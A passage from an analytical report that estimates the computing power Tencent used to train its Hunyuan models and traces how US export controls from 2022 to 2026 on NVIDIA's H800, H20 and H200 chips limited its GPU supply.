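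Their method for choosing the model's size shows roughly how much computation they planned for. They trained small models with 10 million to 1 billion active parameters and fitted curves that relate a computing budget to the best model size and amount of text. The curves gave an optimum of 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens. Working backwards from either number gives a budget of about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

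### An illustration with 8,192 H800s

Suppose that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on 8,192 H800s, about the size of the run in the Astral paper, and that they reached 40% of their peak speed. Both numbers are assumptions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter and token:

6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The GPUs would perform 8,192 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁸, operations per second. Training would take about 674,000 seconds, or just under 8 days.

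The usual rule does not fit a mixture-of-experts model that processes long texts, so the developers use their own formula, with 9.59 operations in place of six and a small additional term. It gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and a training time of about 12.5 days. Neither estimate includes failures, restarts, test runs or the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

With the same number of A800s at the same 40%, the two estimates become 25 and 40 days. With a single block of 1,024 H800s, they become 62 and 100 days. All of these training times are feasible for a company of Tencent's size, so the existence of Hunyuan-Large does not prove that Tencent used H800s, let alone that it had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

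### The 2026 models

By 2026 Tencent also needed a lot of computing power to run its models for users. Demand for Hy3, or Hunyuan 3, overloaded the company's systems after the model's release in July and forced Tencent to expand capacity rapidly, according to Caixin's *Tencent Expands AI Computing Capacity After Hy3 Demand Surge* (2026).

The model card for the next generation, Tencent's *Hy4-preview*, does not name the training hardware. Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Hunyuan-Large, but activates only 49 billion for each token. By the six-operation rule, each token would take slightly less computation than in the older model. Tencent writes that it increased the amount of training data but doesn't give the number of tokens, so the calculation for Hunyuan-Large can't be repeated for Hy4 preview.

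The card does include instructions for running the finished model on eight GPUs in an 8-bit format. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 770 gigabytes, while eight H800s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Tencent's recommended setup therefore requires GPUs with more memory than the H800.

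## How export rules ended the supply of H800s

Tencent began deploying its Astral network in July 2023 and put H800 servers into beta testing the following month. By the end of October, NVIDIA could no longer ship H800s to China without a US licence, because the US government had changed the measurements it used to decide which chips needed one.

### The link-speed test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, set the rules that shaped the H800. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created category 3A090 for advanced computing chips. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and BIS would presume that most applications should be denied. The chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022.

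A chip fell into the category only if it met two conditions. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) explains that this data rate counts traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except those to its working memory.

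NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. The A800 and H800 did not meet the second, because NVIDIA had cut their NVLink bandwidth to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's link to the CPU also counts, but if it matches the H100's, it adds 128 gigabytes per second, and the total of 528 is still below the limit.

The export test did little to hold back a company in Tencent's position, because it did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips with slow enough links, or the network between servers.

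### The October 2023 rule

A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule, and Baker McKenzie describes how it replaced the old performance score with "total processing performance". This is again a chip's peak speed multiplied by bit length, and speeds that depend on sparsity do not count. The main threshold stayed at 4,800. For the H800 the sum is:

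989 × 16 = 15,824

The H800's score is more than three times the threshold. Using the chip's 8-bit speed gives almost the same score, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The A800 scores 4,992, the same as the A100, which is only 4% above the threshold.

| Chip | Peak BF16 arithmetic | Total processing performance | NVLink | Below the October 2022 limits | Below the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
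| A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | No | No |
| A800 | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Yes | No |
| H100 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | No | No |
| H800 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | Yes | No |
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

BIS also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a manufacturer could divide one restricted chip into several smaller ones and sell those together. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule covers chips with a total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a total processing performance of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 3.2.

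The rule officially took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the American Economic Association's extract from the Federal Register, but the restrictions applied to NVIDIA sooner. Toh reports in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that NVIDIA's October filings listed the H800 among the restricted products, and that the company disclosed late that month that the restrictions were already in effect. NVIDIA had named Tencent as a user of the chip in March, so Tencent could openly take deliveries for about seven months. Its cloud customers had known the H800 server, as a beta product, for less than three months.

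The controls apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within China. They did not require Tencent to return or switch off H800s it already had, and renting out computing time does not transfer the chip. So in February 2026, Tencent Cloud still documented its H800 servers for customers on its approved list. But Tencent could no longer add to its stock or replace chips that failed.

### How large the stockpile was

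Tencent's president, Martin Lau, discussed the ban with analysts on 15 November 2023, two days before it officially took effect. Bloomberg (2023) quotes him as saying that Tencent had been the first to order H800s and held one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. In *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*, Deng reports him as saying that Tencent had enough chips to develop Hunyuan "for at least a couple more generations". Lau did not say when Tencent had placed the order or how many chips it had received.

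Even if Tencent ordered H800s first, it may not have been the first to install them. The claim about inventory covers all of Tencent's AI chips, including older ones, so it does not show that Tencent had more H800s than its rivals.

The amount of computing in a "generation" also isn't fixed. Under the earlier assumptions about Hunyuan-Large, 1,024 H800s could have trained that model in two to three and a half months. A few thousand would therefore have been enough for two more models of that size, although developers also need GPUs for experiments and failed training runs. Lau was speaking to investors a month after the ban and had good reason to reassure them, but the claim could have been true even if the stockpile was fairly small.

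Tencent's accounts allow a rough estimate of the most H800s it could have bought in the first nine months of 2023. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2023) reports capital expenditure of 8.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2023, compared with 4.0 billion in the previous quarter and 2.4 billion a year earlier. The nine-month total was 16.4 billion yuan. At the reported price of about 2 million yuan per H800 server, that would have bought about 8,200 servers, or 65,000 GPUs, if Tencent had bought nothing else.

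The spending figure also covers ordinary servers, buildings and land rights, so the number of H800s that entered Tencent's accounts by September is probably well below 65,000. Third-quarter spending alone could have bought at most 32,000. The jump in spending that quarter fits a rush to buy, although Tencent does not attribute it to GPUs. As a large buyer, Tencent may have paid less per server, and these figures would exclude chips that arrived in October. Even so, 100,000 H800s would have cost about 25 billion yuan, 50% more than Tencent spent on all fixed and intangible assets in those nine months, so it almost certainly did not own that many.

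A lower limit on Tencent's stockpile can only be estimated by comparison with Kuaishou, a short-video company. According to a Morningstar analyst's note cited by Bloomberg and based on a meeting with Kuaishou, the company had stockpiled 10,000 A800s. If that is right and Tencent's inventory was one of China's largest, Tencent presumably had more than 10,000 AI chips of all kinds. How many were H800s is unknown.

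### Training first, customers later

According to BusinessLive's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local*, Lau also said that Tencent planned to keep most of its high-performance chips for training, move inference to weaker ones and look for Chinese suppliers. He expected the ban to hurt the cloud business, because Tencent would have less computing power to rent out. Tencent had designed HCC's H800 servers for rental, so any it kept for Hunyuan were unavailable to customers.

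NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so matching the peak speed of 8,192 H800s would take almost 55,000 H20s.

The H20's disadvantage against the H800 is much smaller when running a finished model than when training one. To produce each new token, a GPU has to read a large amount of data from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with it, at least when it serves few users at once. The H20 also has more memory than the H800 and a full-speed NVLink.

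Tencent has put considerable work into software for the H20. In 2026, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, adopted two parts of Tencent's inference software and reported that they perform best on that chip. One is a scheduler for batches that mix long and short conversations. Older software can leave much of the GPU idle while it finishes the longest conversation. Tencent's scheduler cuts all the conversations into pieces of 64 tokens and spreads the pieces evenly over the GPU's processors. The calculation ran almost three times as fast when one conversation was far longer than the others, but no faster when all were short and equal in length. With both parts installed, Hy3 on eight H20s took about 24% less time to produce its first token and about 17% less for each later one. Tencent uses the same software to serve Hunyuan to the public, so H20s very likely do a good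 share of that work.

The supply of H20s was not secure. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to export them as well. In July the US government told NVIDIA that it would grant licences, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Lau's forecast about the cloud business came true, by Lau's own account. According to Sun in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*, Lau told analysts in November 2025 that Tencent gave internal use priority when AI chips were scarce, and that cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster. Capital expenditure had fallen by 24% from a year earlier, to 13.0 billion yuan, as one would expect if Tencent could not buy all the chips it wanted. But a shortage is also a convenient explanation for slow growth, and Tencent did not say how much revenue it had lost.

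### Supply in 2026

In January 2026 the United States partly reversed its policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including NVIDIA's H200, its equivalents, and less advanced chips. The bureau was therefore prepared to license the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800 it had cut off in 2023, but more memory and faster links.

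The new policy limited a manufacturer's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it shipped to customers in the United States, according to the text published by the Federal Register. Buyers also had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, which directly affects a cloud company because its business is remote use. A licence permits a sale but does not guarantee one, and Tencent has not announced how many H200s it received, if any.

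Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence from 19 November to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and BIS counts linked sites as one. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

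Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s, which it calls almost nothing for a model that needs a 10,000-GPU cluster. An H800 has the same score as an H200, so the limit would equal about 95 of Tencent's H800 servers, fewer than the 128 in one block of the Astral network. If the Hunyuan training run on about 8,000 GPUs had used H800s, it would have required roughly ten times the limit.

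The rule also requires licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. That exemption could matter to Tencent, which uses AI to choose advertisements and videos, but it would not help with training Hunyuan.

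Tencent held its next earnings call on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. Lau said that the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they rented it or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). In 2023 he had said that the ban would not affect Hunyuan in the near future.

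The outlook was much better for inference. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as Hy4 flash and were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier. 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, adds that Mitchell had not yet seen the restrictions harm the cloud business. This is a change from Lau's complaint of November 2025. Domestic chips may have relieved the shortage for customers who mainly run models, but Mitchell was speaking before the new rule took effect.

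Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, ten times the amount in the same quarter of 2023. The 527% increase over the same quarter of 2025 partly reflects an unusually low 2025 figure, and Lau said that equipment prices were high. Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) gives the rise over the first nine months as about 179%. Tencent has not disclosed how the spending was split between Chinese and American chips, or how much of its computing power still comes from H800s.

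### Whether the controls achieved their purpose

The US government justified its export rules by what advanced chips can do, regardless of who buys them. In the 2022 rule, BIS argued that China was using them to speed up military decisions, design weapons and monitor its population, and that its policy of "military-civil fusion" made civilian and military buyers hard to tell apart. In the 2023 rule, BIS extended the argument to AI models, writing that those trained on such chips could help improve weapons and other military technology (Federal Register, 2023). Tencent advertised its cluster for language models and scientific computing, but this doesn't matter under BIS's argument, because a large GPU cluster is a general-purpose machine and a foreign government can't easily see what a cloud company's customers do with it.

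Tencent's statements are some of the better evidence that the controls had an effect. Lau, the company's president, has told investors that the cloud business lacks chips and that the next model may be late, and a company president has little to gain from saying either.

The timing is harder to defend, because for a year after October 2022 NVIDIA could sell China a chip with the full arithmetic speed of its best product. BIS effectively admitted this was a problem in 2023, when it said that chips below the earlier limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new rules as closing loopholes. By then Tencent already had its stock of H800s, and it went on to release several generations of Hunyuan. A stricter test in 2022 would have left Tencent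 with A100s and whatever weaker chips NVIDIA could still sell.

Critics also argue that the controls created customers for NVIDIA's Chinese competitors. Lau announced the stockpile and the search for domestic suppliers on the same call. In November 2026 he predicted all Chinese companies would eventually depend on domestic chips, and Tencent's executives expected the latest restrictions to speed this up. According to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Lau expects a slowdown now, with domestic supply catching up later.

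The slowdown is already affecting Tencent's plans, while China's catching up in training is still a forecast. Tencent's evidence for substitution comes from inference, where Chinese chips and better software have clearly helped. China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 before the United States restricted the chips, so it might have built up its own suppliers without the controls, though probably more slowly. In late 2026 Tencent was still short of advanced chips for training its largest models. If domestic chips become good enough for that work, the critics' case will be much stronger.
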